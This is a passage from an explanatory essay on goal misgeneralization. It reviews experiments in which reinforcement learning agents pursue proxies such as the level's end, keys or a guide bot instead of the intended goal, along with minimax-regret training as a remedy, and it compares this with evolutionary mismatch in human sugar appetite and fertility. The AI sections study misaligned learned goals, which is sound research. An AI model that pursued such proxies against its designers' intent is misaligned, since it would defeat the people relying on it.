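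In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

Keys were a means to the reward, and an agent short of keys does well by collecting every one it sees. Langosco's team suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because picking one up happens more often than opening a chest, and is therefore easier to learn as a goal. They compare this to humans, who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. But the agent learned its goal without genes or inherited rewards.

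The agent also did this without learning anything during the test. Training had ended before the test mazes appeared, and its network had no memory from one frame of the game to the next. Its only learning process was the one the designers ran with the correct reward, whereas a human brain keeps learning from its reward circuitry for decades.

### Following the wrong guide

The experimenters chose the tests in CoinRun and in Keys and Chests to make the agents fail, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody set up for that purpose. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gets a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake, and it can see the rewards it has received so far. During training, a bot that knew the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow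 it. The agent got no reward for following the bot as such, although its training included a side task of predicting where the bot was.

The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering skillfully past the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following, but it had never trained with a bot that used a wrong order.

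In two of their other cases, the agent's own success changed the environment. The first is a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits it. One agent trained in games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then played games of 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed every monster but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps, long enough to include periods with few or no monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in games of 200.

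Yudkowsky's point that a capable mind brings about its own distribution shift fits even this small agent rather well. The case also shows that the gap can appear without training being completely ambiguous about the goal. The short-game agent had been rewarded for eating apples and never for shields, so its training contained enough information to work out which mattered. But a strong liking for shields reduced its reward too little in 25 steps for training to remove it.

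In the second case, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, which it usually did, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and could never recover. The agent received feedback throughout, but feedback about overcutting came only after the damage, so it helped only where the trees could grow back.

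### Training that looks for the exceptions

If rare distinguishing levels are what matters, a designer could search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return that the agent's policy actually gets:

*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*)

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *θ* is a level, *V* is the expected return on the true goal, and the maximum is over all policies *π*′. Standard training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training seeks the policy with the smallest regret under the worst mix of levels for that policy. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels in which the agent's regret is high. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps picking mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse goes for the cheese.

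The theory guarantees that any policy within *ε* of the minimax optimum is also within *ε* of the best possible return in later use, whatever the mix of levels. This holds as long as the adversary could have chosen those levels and the policy can observe the whole level it is in.

The experiments used three small grid worlds: the maze with cheese in the corner, a world with the cheese on a dish in training and apart from it later, and a version of Keys and Chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

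With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10 percent of training levels distinguished it from the goal in the corner and key mazes, or about 1 percent in the dish maze. The failing agents did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the distinguishing ones, so they weren't simply incompetent. In the corner maze, every version of minimax training produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The version with the most capable adversary, which could make edited copies of useful levels and had access to the exact best return for each level, prevented the failure in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

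Longer standard training was a poor substitute for adversarial training. When the team extended standard training in the dish maze to 1.5 billion steps, the agent gradually stopped failing with one distinguishing level in 1,000. With fewer distinguishing levels, the gains diminished, and most of the adversarial methods did better after only 200 million steps.

The researchers report serious limits to the remedy. If there are no distinguishing levels, an adversary that only replays or copies levels cannot supply them. Starting from zero, the adversary succeeded only when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Even when some distinguishing levels are present, the adversary needs a good estimate of regret. Regret could be calculated exactly only because a program could solve these small mazes completely. The more practical estimate relied on the best score any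 attempt had reached so far in a level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely reached a good score when chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low, and the adversary that edited levels did worse than standard training. In the corner maze, some of the adversarially trained agents still failed at individual cheese positions.

Another limit is that designers must be able to simulate the unusual situations and give the correct reward in them. This is easy in a maze, because reaching the cheese is the right outcome wherever the cheese is.

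The adversary adds a second level of optimization, by the definition used for brains and genes, because it is an outer search that shapes what the agent learns from without directly changing its behaviour. This extra level brought the agent closer to the intended goal, so adding a level doesn't always reduce control. The effect also depends on what the outer search selects for.

Armstrong and colleagues tried another approach, in which the agent kept both possible goals. After ordinary CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 new levels with moved coins and no rewards. It formed two guesses about what had earned the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". An agent that pursued both guesses got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels. After a person picked which of two images matched the real goal, further training on that guess raised the figure to 71.70 percent.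 The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, but it fits the identifiability argument, since the single piece of information that distinguished the two goals came from outside the original training set.

### Objections

One complaint is that experimenters built in the ambiguity they found, and in many cases this is true. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, and that such examples are little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. The dish maze also favored the proxy, because the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input showed the dish once, even standard training held up fairly well when distinguishing levels were rare.

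The complaint is weaker for CoinRun. The 2018 benchmark's designers had already put the coin at the far right, a regularity any designer might leave in the levels. They wanted to measure generalization, not to cause this failure. The agent that followed the anti-expert also came from other people's research. These cases show that the failure can arise without anyone planning it, but they don't show how common it is.

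The agents are also tiny by today's standards, and they started with no knowledge of the world. A system that had learned about games from human writing might well guess that coins are for collecting. The identifiability argument still applies to such a system, because no learner can get from feedback a distinction that the feedback doesn't contain. But its other sources of information could make it more likely to learn the intended goal. The small agents can't show whether this happens, so language models are the obvious place to look.

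The hardest objection is that behaviour may not reveal a goal. An agent that runs right might have the goal "move right" or "reach the wall", or perhaps nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Langosco's team investigated this in their CoinRun agent, which was trained using two linked networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward is coming. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still valued the spot just before the wall most, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The same training run had therefore produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

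The true reward keeps correcting the critic throughout training, which never happens to a person's inherited reward circuitry. So the critic is not a second level of optimization in the way that circuitry is, even though it guides what the actor learns. The flight-booking assistant, which has no critic, can fail in the same way.

Later work on another maze shows how easily an observer can misdescribe an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the original images for the agent had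 made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. With that fixed, most agents still chose the gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The pattern seems to come from how computers store colour. Yellow is a mix of the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will also pursue a green line, mostly because of its colour rather than its shape. This explains much of the pattern but not all of it.

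These results undercut the claim that the agents had learned "colour". They also support the argument about feedback more directly than any other experiment here. The agents were trained by the same procedure with the same reward, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting parameters and training levels. They did equally well in training but then went for different objects. In a batch of 512 agents, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who had trained and tested only that agent would not have known it was unusual.

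Newer evidence suggests that such preferences are at least orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set that included colours and shapes it had never seen. For each of 108 agents, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, like a chess rating. In 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

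In these mazes, shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the original finding. After training on a second target, agents also kept some preference for features of the first. So what an agent pursues in a new situation may depend on its whole training history, including stages that its designers regard as finished. Brown and Young used one type of network and one seed per training sequence, and the ranking of shape and colour probably wouldn't carry over to other systems.

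A consistent ranking still doesn't prove that the agent has an inner goal. Shah and colleagues deliberately define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, without requiring that the system represent a goal or want anything. Behaviour is enough to show an outcome gap, since the agent could have collected the coin and didn't. The evidence for a motive gap is weaker, because it depends on inferring something like a motive from how the agent moved.

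### Direct training in a changed environment

These experiments cover one of the four cases in the table, direct optimization in a changed environment. An outcome gap can appear in this case, so this kind of failure doesn't require a second level of optimization.

But a changed environment isn't sufficient by itself. The agents that had seen a few misplaced coins in training faced the same change as the others and mostly coped with it. The failures arose when the environment changed in a way that the training levels had left out or made very rare. In the cell with direct training and no change, the CoinRun agent reliably reached the coin, so it had little or no outcome gap. Yet its parameters were fixed before anyone moved the coin, so whatever made it run past the coin was already in place.

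A changed environment can produce such a gap with only one level of optimization, but this doesn't rule out a role for the second level in humans. Unlike CoinRun's designers, who could reward exactly what they wanted, natural selection had no way to reward genetic fitness itself in a brain that had no concept of it. Two-level optimization may well explain why people came to want sweetness and sex, and it may have made the human gap wider than direct training would have.

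## Does the taste for sugar fit the changed-environment explanation?

The human appetite for sugar is the standard example of a drive that once served fitness and now works against it. Biologists call this an *evolutionary mismatch*, and a plausible story is not enough to establish one. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) breaks the claim into three parts: a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a new environment (E2). Researchers have to show what T did in E1 and that it does more harm in E2. They should also identify the population, give evidence that the trait is heritable, and explain how it causes the harm. T need not have been useful in E1. For example, birds on remote islands may have lost their fear of predators because nothing there selected for it, and they still suffer a mismatch when cats or rats arrive.

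Some cases pass this test easily. Aquatic insects looking for a pond often land on solar panels and lay their eggs there, where the eggs die. Horváth and colleagues, whose 2010 experiments Lloyd's team describe, suspected that the insects find water by its reflected light, which is polarized, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. They found that light from the panels was more strongly polarized than light from water, and that several species preferred the panels when given a choice. Adding white borders that did not polarize light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

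The solar panel is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one. T is the attraction to polarized reflections, E1 is a landscape where only water produced them, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels.

Sweet taste is harder to test, and the first difficulty is choosing the trait, T. Lloyd and colleagues warn against choosing a disease, because one such as atherosclerosis (hardening of the arteries) may hardly have existed in E1. For sugar, T should therefore be the attraction to sweetness rather than diabetes or tooth decay. That attraction seems to be inborn. In *Learning of food preferences*, Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021) list it, along with the avoidance of bitterness, among the few food biases that omnivores have from birth.

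The taste for sugar was probably useful in E1 too, since honey is the most energy-dense food in nature. *Do Striped Hyenas Have a Sweet Tooth?* notes that several carnivores have lost the receptor for sweetness, which makes sense if selection preserves the receptor mainly in animals that need to find sweet food. But nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would compare ordinary foragers with foragers who don't care for sugar.

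### How much sugar foragers eat

Measurements of recent foragers' diets don't support the simplest version of the changed-environment explanation, in which our ancestors rarely tasted anything sweet and we taste it all day. Lieberman, Worthington and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing measured dietary variation within and between tropical hunter-gatherer groups*, compiled 15 studies of 11 groups. The table gives the share of calories from honey and from all sugars, including those in fruit, for six of the groups.

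| Group | Honey (% of calories) | All sugars (% of calories) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania (two studies) | 5 and 18 | 25 and 36 |
| Aché, Paraguay (two studies) | 3 and 22 | 17 and 29 |
| Efe, Congo basin | 15 | 24 |
| Batek, Malaysia | 12 | 20 |
| San, southern Africa (two studies) | 0 and 0 | 4 and 14 |
| Kunwinjku, Australia | 0.4 | 2 |

For comparison, Americans get a little over 13 percent of their calories from added sugar, according to the US government's dietary guidelines for 2020–2025. With the sugar in fruit and milk, the total is roughly a fifth. The Batek, who rank in the middle of the 11 groups for total sugar, get about the same share, and the Hadza get more.

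These figures are rough. Lieberman and colleagues point out that every group studied traded with farmers or other outsiders, that researchers often missed what people ate away from camp, and that a study of one season can mislead. Neither Hadza study weighed all the food over several seasons and years, but other estimates for the Hadza fall between those two studies' figures. *Oral health in transition* puts honey and bee larvae together at 11 to 15 percent of calories for those living in the bush. These figures don't show what people ate 50,000 years ago, but they make it hard to argue that a high-sugar diet is new.

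A diet high in sugar also doesn't seem to be enough to cause the diseases people blame on it. *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* reports that obesity and diabetes are rare among the Hadza, whose blood pressure and body weight are low by Western standards. But the Hadza also walk a lot and eat few processed foods, so comparing them with Western populations can't isolate the effect of sugar.

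The way people get sugar has changed more clearly. Hadza men and women both rank honey as their favourite food, and *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* describes men climbing tall baobab trees to raid the nests of stinging bees. A person with a fridge can get sweet food without that effort or risk. Industrial processing has also removed fibre from foods and added refined sugar to some that were never sweet. Lieberman and colleagues date the start of this to about two centuries ago, or some eight generations, which is probably too short a time for much genetic adaptation. The relevant E2 is therefore a world in which sweet food is cheap, refined and always available.

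The usual comparison with supernormal stimuli is therefore a loose one. A solar panel gives insects a stronger signal of water than any pond does, but a soft drink is less sweet than honey, which is about four-fifths sugar by weight, compared with about a tenth for the drink. Soft drinks exceed anything in E1 in their availability, because people can have one after another without waiting.

### What the brain rewards

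Nearly everything sweet in a forager's environment contains calories, so we can't tell by watching foragers eat whether their brains reward the sweetness or the energy. Researchers have separated the two in mice by using artificial sweeteners, which provide sweetness without calories, and by giving sugar to mice that can't taste sweetness.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used mice without a working *Trpm5* gene, which the tongue needs to detect sweetness. These mice still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, and drinking it released dopamine in a part of the brain associated with reward. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had neither effect on them. Normal mice did prefer sucralose, as Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* reports, so either cue can attract an animal without the other.

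The sweet-blind mice had to learn their preference for sugar. In a later experiment, reported in *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2012), Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues first identified which side of the cage each mouse preferred to drink from. For six days, in half-hour daily sessions, they alternated water on that side with sugar water on the other. They then offered both together. The mice drank more of the sugar water than they had before training, but only five of the seven whose brain activity the team recorded took more than half their licks from the sugar spout.

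Normal animals learn in the same way about foods they can taste. Berthoud and colleagues describe mice choosing between a sugar solution and an equally sweet artificial one. The mice need a day or more to start favouring the sugar, but once they have learned the difference they pick it within two minutes. Researchers can also put the sugar directly into the stomach. For example, a rat gets a grape-flavoured drink with an infusion of sugar and a cherry-flavoured drink with an infusion of water. In later tests without sugar, rats and mice choose the flavour that came with sugar 70 to 90 percent of the time. They learn to prefer even bitter and sour flavours that they dislike from birth.

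The inherited circuitry therefore produces at least two rewards, an immediate one for sweetness and a slower one for sugar's effects after swallowing. These rewards depend on different neural pathways. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that silencing nerve cells that carry signals from the gut stopped mice from learning to prefer sugar but left their inborn attraction to sweetness intact.

So real mammals have something close to a reward for feeling well fed after a meal, which the imaginary 100-day animal lacked in its tenth valley. They seem to have evolved a way to check one proxy against another within a lifetime.

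The check is also a proxy. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced the signal to cells in the gut lining that pass it to the brain within seconds. Those cells also respond to a molecule similar to glucose that the body absorbs but cannot burn. Berthoud and colleagues report that infusing this molecule into the stomach is enough to make mice learn to like a flavour, while some strains do not learn to like one from fructose, which has as many calories as glucose.

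The system does respond to energy to some extent, though. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, real glucose produced much stronger preferences than the imitation did, and only real glucose raised dopamine when researchers infused it into the vein that leads from the gut to the liver. The brain seems to reward both a particular molecule and some consequence of using it. These are better guides to nourishment than taste is, but neither measures the number of descendants.

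The evidence in humans is more limited. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* describes a brain-scanning study by Frank and colleagues in which people couldn't tell sugar from sucralose at matched sweetness, yet only the sugar activated dopamine regions in the midbrain. A recent trial in healthy young adults, *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, had less clear-cut results. A drink with 25 grams of sugar and drinks with low-calorie sweeteners had similar effects on appetite and on blood flow in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, but it was the drinks containing stevia that altered activity in reward areas. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the mouse results don't show how children choose their food. People probably also learn from the after-effects of sugar,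 but it is uncertain how much this affects what they eat.

If they do, lifetime learning makes the sugar problem worse. In E1, the signal from the gut would have taught an animal to prefer sweet foods that supplied energy over those that didn't. Refined sugar both tastes sweet and delivers glucose, so a good learner ends up wanting it more than the harmless substitute.

Learning could in principle also put people off sugar. Berthoud and colleagues note that animals quickly learn to avoid a flavour that was followed by a stomach upset. But type 2 diabetes usually takes years or decades to develop, so it can't be traced to any particular meal.

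### Harm to health and harm to fitness

*Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* reports an experiment that comes close to the missing comparison between eaters with and without a taste for sweetness. Female mice lived on a high-fat diet, with or without a ball of chocolate. Normal mice ate 16 kilocalories a day without the chocolate and 18 with it, while mice lacking the *Trpm5* gene ate 13 either way. The mice lacking the gene ate a third as much chocolate as the normal mice and gained less weight. The gene also affects bitter and savoury tastes, so sweetness may not explain all of these differences, but the result fits the idea that a taste for sweet food is a disadvantage where rich food is unlimited.

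However, the researchers measured weight, not offspring. Lloyd and colleagues count harm to either fitness or welfare as a mismatch, and their example is a disease that appears too late in life to affect reproduction much. That rule is sensible for medicine, but harm to welfare alone doesn't create an outcome gap.

Sugar's best-known harms tend to come late in life. Suppose a woman raises three children and in old age helps her daughter enough for one more grandchild to survive. That grandchild adds 1/2 to her inclusive fitness. If heart disease kills her before she can help, she loses that 1/2, which is substantial. But where nearly every child survives with or without a grandmother's help, as in most countries with plenty of refined sugar, the same early death barely reduces her inclusive fitness.

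Lieberman and colleagues explain that selection will promote a taste for foods that cause illness and early death if those foods raise fertility during the reproductive years, and they name honey as a possible example. A forager who has more children because she eats honey at 25 may well have higher fitness even if it harms her health at 60. The damage to health therefore doesn't by itself count against the taste being an adaptation, either in the past or today.

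The taste for sugar may do some harm to fitness. Obesity and type 2 diabetes can make it harder to conceive, and both now affect many people in their twenties and thirties. But women who are short of food also conceive less easily, and cheap calories have made such shortages rarer. Most couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could, so a modest drop in fertility may not change the size of their families. To establish a departure from fitness, researchers would have to show that people with a stronger inherited taste for sugar leave fewer descendants, not just that sugar contributes to illness.

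### Which cause the sugar case supports

The changed environment explains well why sugar damages health. People were attracted to sweetness long before refined sugar became cheap, and the Hadza eat plenty of honey without much obesity or diabetes. But sugar is much weaker evidence of an outcome gap in fitness than its popularity as an example suggests.

The motive gap, however, doesn't depend on refined sugar. A Hadza man climbing a baobab tree wants honey, and his environment is much closer to E1 than a supermarket is. Indirect reward explains why he wants it, since genes could tie reward to sweetness and glucose but not to descendants.

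More direct control over eating would probably not have prevented the trouble with sugar. If evolution could have adjusted eating habits after every meal according to the meal's effect on fitness, it would have reinforced eating honey nearly every time throughout E1, and so produced an eater who takes sweet food whenever it is there. Once the environment changed, the same feedback could start to correct the habit within one lifetime. But it would correct little if sugar does most of its damage after people have raised their children, because that damage would have little effect on fitness.

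## Do contraception and small families fit the changed-environment explanation?

The changed-environment explanation makes two predictions about family size. In older conditions, people should have had close to the number of children that left them the most descendants, and once conditions changed, they should have fallen well below it. People writing about evolution and AI usually consider only the second prediction, citing condoms and low birth rates. But if people had always fallen far short, a changed environment couldn't be the cause.

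### The best number of births

The best number is rarely the largest possible, because each new child competes with its brothers and sisters for milk, food and attention. If a woman has *n* births and each child survives with probability *s*(*n*), the number of children she can expect to raise is

*R*(*n*) = *n* × *s*(*n*)

*R* stops rising when one more birth would cost her as much in the survival of her other children as it adds.

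Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, estimated this trade-off from surveys of 101,195 mothers in 27 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. One child died for every 5.9 who reached age five. Each additional birth lowered the odds of survival for each of a mother's children by 14 percent, after allowing for her age, height, schooling, wealth and marital status.

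Even if each extra birth cuts every child's odds of survival by 14 percent, the number of births that produces the most survivors is very high. If a mother of five faces exactly the average odds, each child has a 0.855 chance of reaching age five, and she can expect 4.28 survivors. A sixth birth lowers each child's chance to 0.835 but raises the expected number of survivors to 5.01. The gain shrinks with each further birth, and the expected number peaks at about 8.5 survivors with 15 births.

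Lawson and colleagues' own estimates, which account for differences between mothers, are similar. For Mali, where child mortality was highest, they put the optimum at around 14 births for tall, educated, wealthy urban women and around 19 for short, poor rural women without schooling. Average fertility in the 27 countries ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births. Modern contraceptives can't explain most of the gap between actual fertility and the estimated optimum, since only 18 percent of married women in the region used them.

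These figures seem to count against the first prediction. But fewer than 5 percent of the mothers had more than ten births, so the optimum is in a range where the researchers had almost no data. Africa in the 2000s also wasn't the environment in which human reproduction evolved. Studies of foragers and of farmers without modern medicine cover conditions closer to that environment.

### Foragers and farmers

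The best-known case is the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari. The anthropologist Nancy Howell found that !Kung mothers who lived by foraging gave birth about every four years. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones recall that Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly built their "backload" model to explain this long interval. A !Kung mother carried her youngest child on foraging trips and brought home heavy loads of nuts. If her births had been closer together, she would have had two small children to carry and more children to feed.

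In 1986 Blurton Jones tested the idea against the women's reproductive histories. He concluded that the usual interval between births, about four years, was also the one that left the most surviving children. If so, women who had only about five births were raising about as many surviving children as they could.

In *Fitness and fertility among Kalahari !Kung*, Pennington and Harpending (1988) reached the opposite conclusion using data Harpending collected in 1967 and 1968. Children in larger families did not die more often in either of the two !Kung populations they studied. Women with more births had more children who reached reproductive age, so low fertility meant fewer descendants.

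The low birth rate of the !Kung may have been caused by disease. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell cite Harpending's suggestion that sexually transmitted infections of the reproductive tract had stopped the !Kung population from growing. These infections became much more common when larger numbers of herders arrived in the 1950s. If so, the people anthropologists took as a model of ancient life were already living in a changed environment.

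The Ache of Paraguay lived as forest foragers until 1971. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado interviewed them between 1977 and 1995 and reconstructed their births and deaths from before and after they left the forest. As in Blurton Jones's study of the !Kung, children born after a short interval died more often. But the effect was much too weak to make the usual interval the best one. Ache women had about 8.3 births each, and Hill and Hurtado calculated that the women would have left more descendants by having their babies much closer together.

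The same women did come close to the best age for starting a family. Heavier Ache women conceived again sooner, so a girl who grew for longer before having children would be more fertile afterwards, but she would have fewer reproductive years and might die before having a child. In Hill and Hurtado's model of these effects, the optimal age at first birth was close to the real average of 17.5 years. With !Kung growth and death rates, the optimum was about 19, which also matched the real age. The model was less accurate about size, predicting that women would be heavier at first birth than they were.

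The clearest case for the first prediction comes from the Dogon, a farming people in Mali. Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie reported in 2002 that the expected number of surviving children peaked at 10.5 births, with 4.1 children expected to reach age ten. They found that 83 percent of women had between 7 and 13 births, a range in which the expected number of survivors was statistically indistinguishable from the peak.

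That test is generous because the curve is flat near its top and the sample was small, so women with seven births and women with 13 both count as having the best number. Still, Lawson's team considers the study's methods better than most, since it followed children over time instead of relying on mothers' memories. Each additional Dogon child raised the odds of a child's death by 26 percent, a much larger increase than in the surveys.

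| Population | Births per woman | Births that would leave the most surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung foragers | 4.7 to 5.05 | Disputed: about the actual number, or more |
| Ache foragers | 8.3 | More, with much shorter intervals |
| Dogon farmers | 7 to 13 for most women | 10.5 |
| 27 African countries, 2003–2008 | 3.3 to 7.3 (national averages) | 14 to 19 in Mali |

### Costs that the calculations miss

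If 15 births really left more descendants than seven, genes for weaning babies earlier and conceiving again sooner should have spread long ago. This shows that the calculated optimum is wrong only if we assume that selection had brought people close to the best number, which is the point in question. There is some independent evidence, which is more useful, that the calculation left out drawbacks of extra births.

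One such harm is to the parents. *Examining the trade-offs between human fertility and longevity over three centuries*, a 2021 analysis of European family trees, found that people with more children may have lived shorter lives, especially women. The effect on women shrank greatly, mostly during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as living conditions improved. The African surveys included only living mothers, so they miss the most extreme cases, in which a mother died in childbirth, and don't show what then happened to her other children.

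Other disadvantages of having many children appear only in the next generation. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using church registers that the clergy were legally required to keep. Among landless families, but not among landowning ones, each extra birth added less than the one before to a woman's contribution to later generations. A survey that follows children only to their fifth birthday would miss any disadvantage that arises later.

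Help from relatives can also hide the harm of having children too quickly. Hill and Hurtado suggest that an Ache grandmother gains most by helping the daughter who has had too many children too quickly, since those children are most at risk. With her help they survive, and the short birth intervals look harmless. But her other daughter's children may have done worse because they got less help, and in a comparison of mothers this would appear as that daughter's misfortune. Measuring inclusive fitness requires counting both families, but the usual survey covers one mother at a time.

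Finally, most women could not have had 15 or 19 births even if that had been the best number. Breastfeeding and hunger both delay the return of ovulation, and populations have rarely averaged more than eight births per woman. A number that a woman's body could not reach doesn't count towards the outcome gap. Lawson and colleagues think the physical strain of pregnancy, which they could not detect in their data, may have kept births down.

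So the first prediction has only partial support. The Dogon may have had close to the best number of children for their fitness, and Ache women began childbearing at about the best age. Elsewhere, researchers have found that people had fewer children than the estimated optimum, but those estimates are probably too high. People in the past may well have fallen short of the best reproductive outcome, but nobody has shown that the shortfall was both large and avoidable.

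### Birth control before modern methods

People limited births deliberately long before the twentieth century. An Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BC gives recipes for vaginal contraceptives, and the Greek physician Soranus described several more in the second century AD. Little is known about how well these methods worked or how many couples used them.

Abstinence probably mattered more. Yoruba couples in Nigeria traditionally avoided sex for up to three years after a birth to protect the breastfeeding child. Infanticide also occurred. Howell recorded it in only about one in a hundred !Kung births, but it was more common among the forest Ache, where children who had lost a parent were especially at risk.

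Whether preventing a birth or killing a newborn lowers a parent's fitness depends on what happens to the other children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baby arrives while its brother is 15 months old and still needs his mother's milk. If she tries to raise both, each has a 0.4 chance of surviving, so she can expect 0.8 survivors. If she raises only the older boy, his chance is 0.9, so she can expect 0.9 survivors. Lawson's team did find that twins and children born close together had markedly lower odds of survival.

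Long abstinence after a birth would therefore often have left couples with more surviving children, despite fewer births. This makes premodern birth control weak evidence of an old outcome gap. It does suggest that couples had some control over their fertility well before they used it to stop at two children.

### New Mexico and Sweden

Low fertility in rich countries might still increase fitness if children from small families, with more schooling and a larger inheritance, went on to raise more children of their own. Under this adaptive hypothesis, having fewer children leads to more descendants in the grandchildren's generation or later.

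Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 1995 with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from larger families had less schooling and lower incomes, as the hypothesis requires. But they did not have fewer children as a result, and men who had more children had more grandchildren, so no moderate family size produced the most grandchildren.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) describes the New Mexico sample as possibly biased and uses much better data. The study followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their recorded descendants up to the end of 2009. The cohort members had 1.7 children each on average, and those children had 1.8, which makes about three grandchildren per cohort member.

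By 2009 the family lines were at different stages, so the researchers also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. They multiplied the number of children each living descendant could still expect by that descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would add 1.6 × 1/4 = 0.4. A son aged 65 would add almost nothing himself, because his contribution had already passed to his children.

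Estimated fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, over the whole range and in families of both high and low social position. If moderate-sized families did best in the long run, it should have levelled off or fallen in the larger families. The number of children accounted for 71 percent of the variation in estimated fitness. On average, someone with four children could expect about twice the long-term contribution of someone with two.

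Investing in a small family did bring other benefits. Cohort members who grew up with at most one sibling got better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more than those from families of seven or more. Some of this advantage lasted into their grandchildren's generation. But people from the large families had at least as many children and grandchildren.

The result is a correlation, and people who choose to have six children differ from people who choose two. A couple who would have chosen two might not raise six as successfully. The study also can't test whether inherited wealth saves a family line in a famine or an invasion, because Sweden had neither after 1915. But nobody has found a long-term reproductive benefit from having fewer children in a modern population, and this study covered four generations.

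Fertility has fallen further since then. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable where few children die. South Korea's rate was about 0.75 in 2024. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a 2022 study of Chilean women past childbearing age, found that they had 2.7 children on average, and that women of higher social position, who could most easily afford large families, had fewer.

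### Wanting fewer children

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists two competing hypotheses for how contraception could have produced this decline. Under the first, selection never gave humans a psychology for choosing family size, and none was necessary while sex reliably led to babies. Contraception would then have separated sex from births, so that people who wanted only sex no longer had children as a by-product. Under the second, parents have such a psychology, but it responds to modern economies in a way that reduces fitness. Contraception would then have served people who had already decided on a small family for other reasons.

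The timing favours the second. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the fall in French fertility to the beginning of the nineteenth century, and the fall in most of the rest of Europe, North America and Australasia to between 1880 and 1920. The contraceptive pill did not go on sale until 1960. Rubber condoms were available from the middle of the nineteenth century, but French couples were already having smaller families by then, mainly through withdrawal. The Uppsala cohort fits this pattern too, since even its youngest members were 35 when Sweden approved the pill in 1964.

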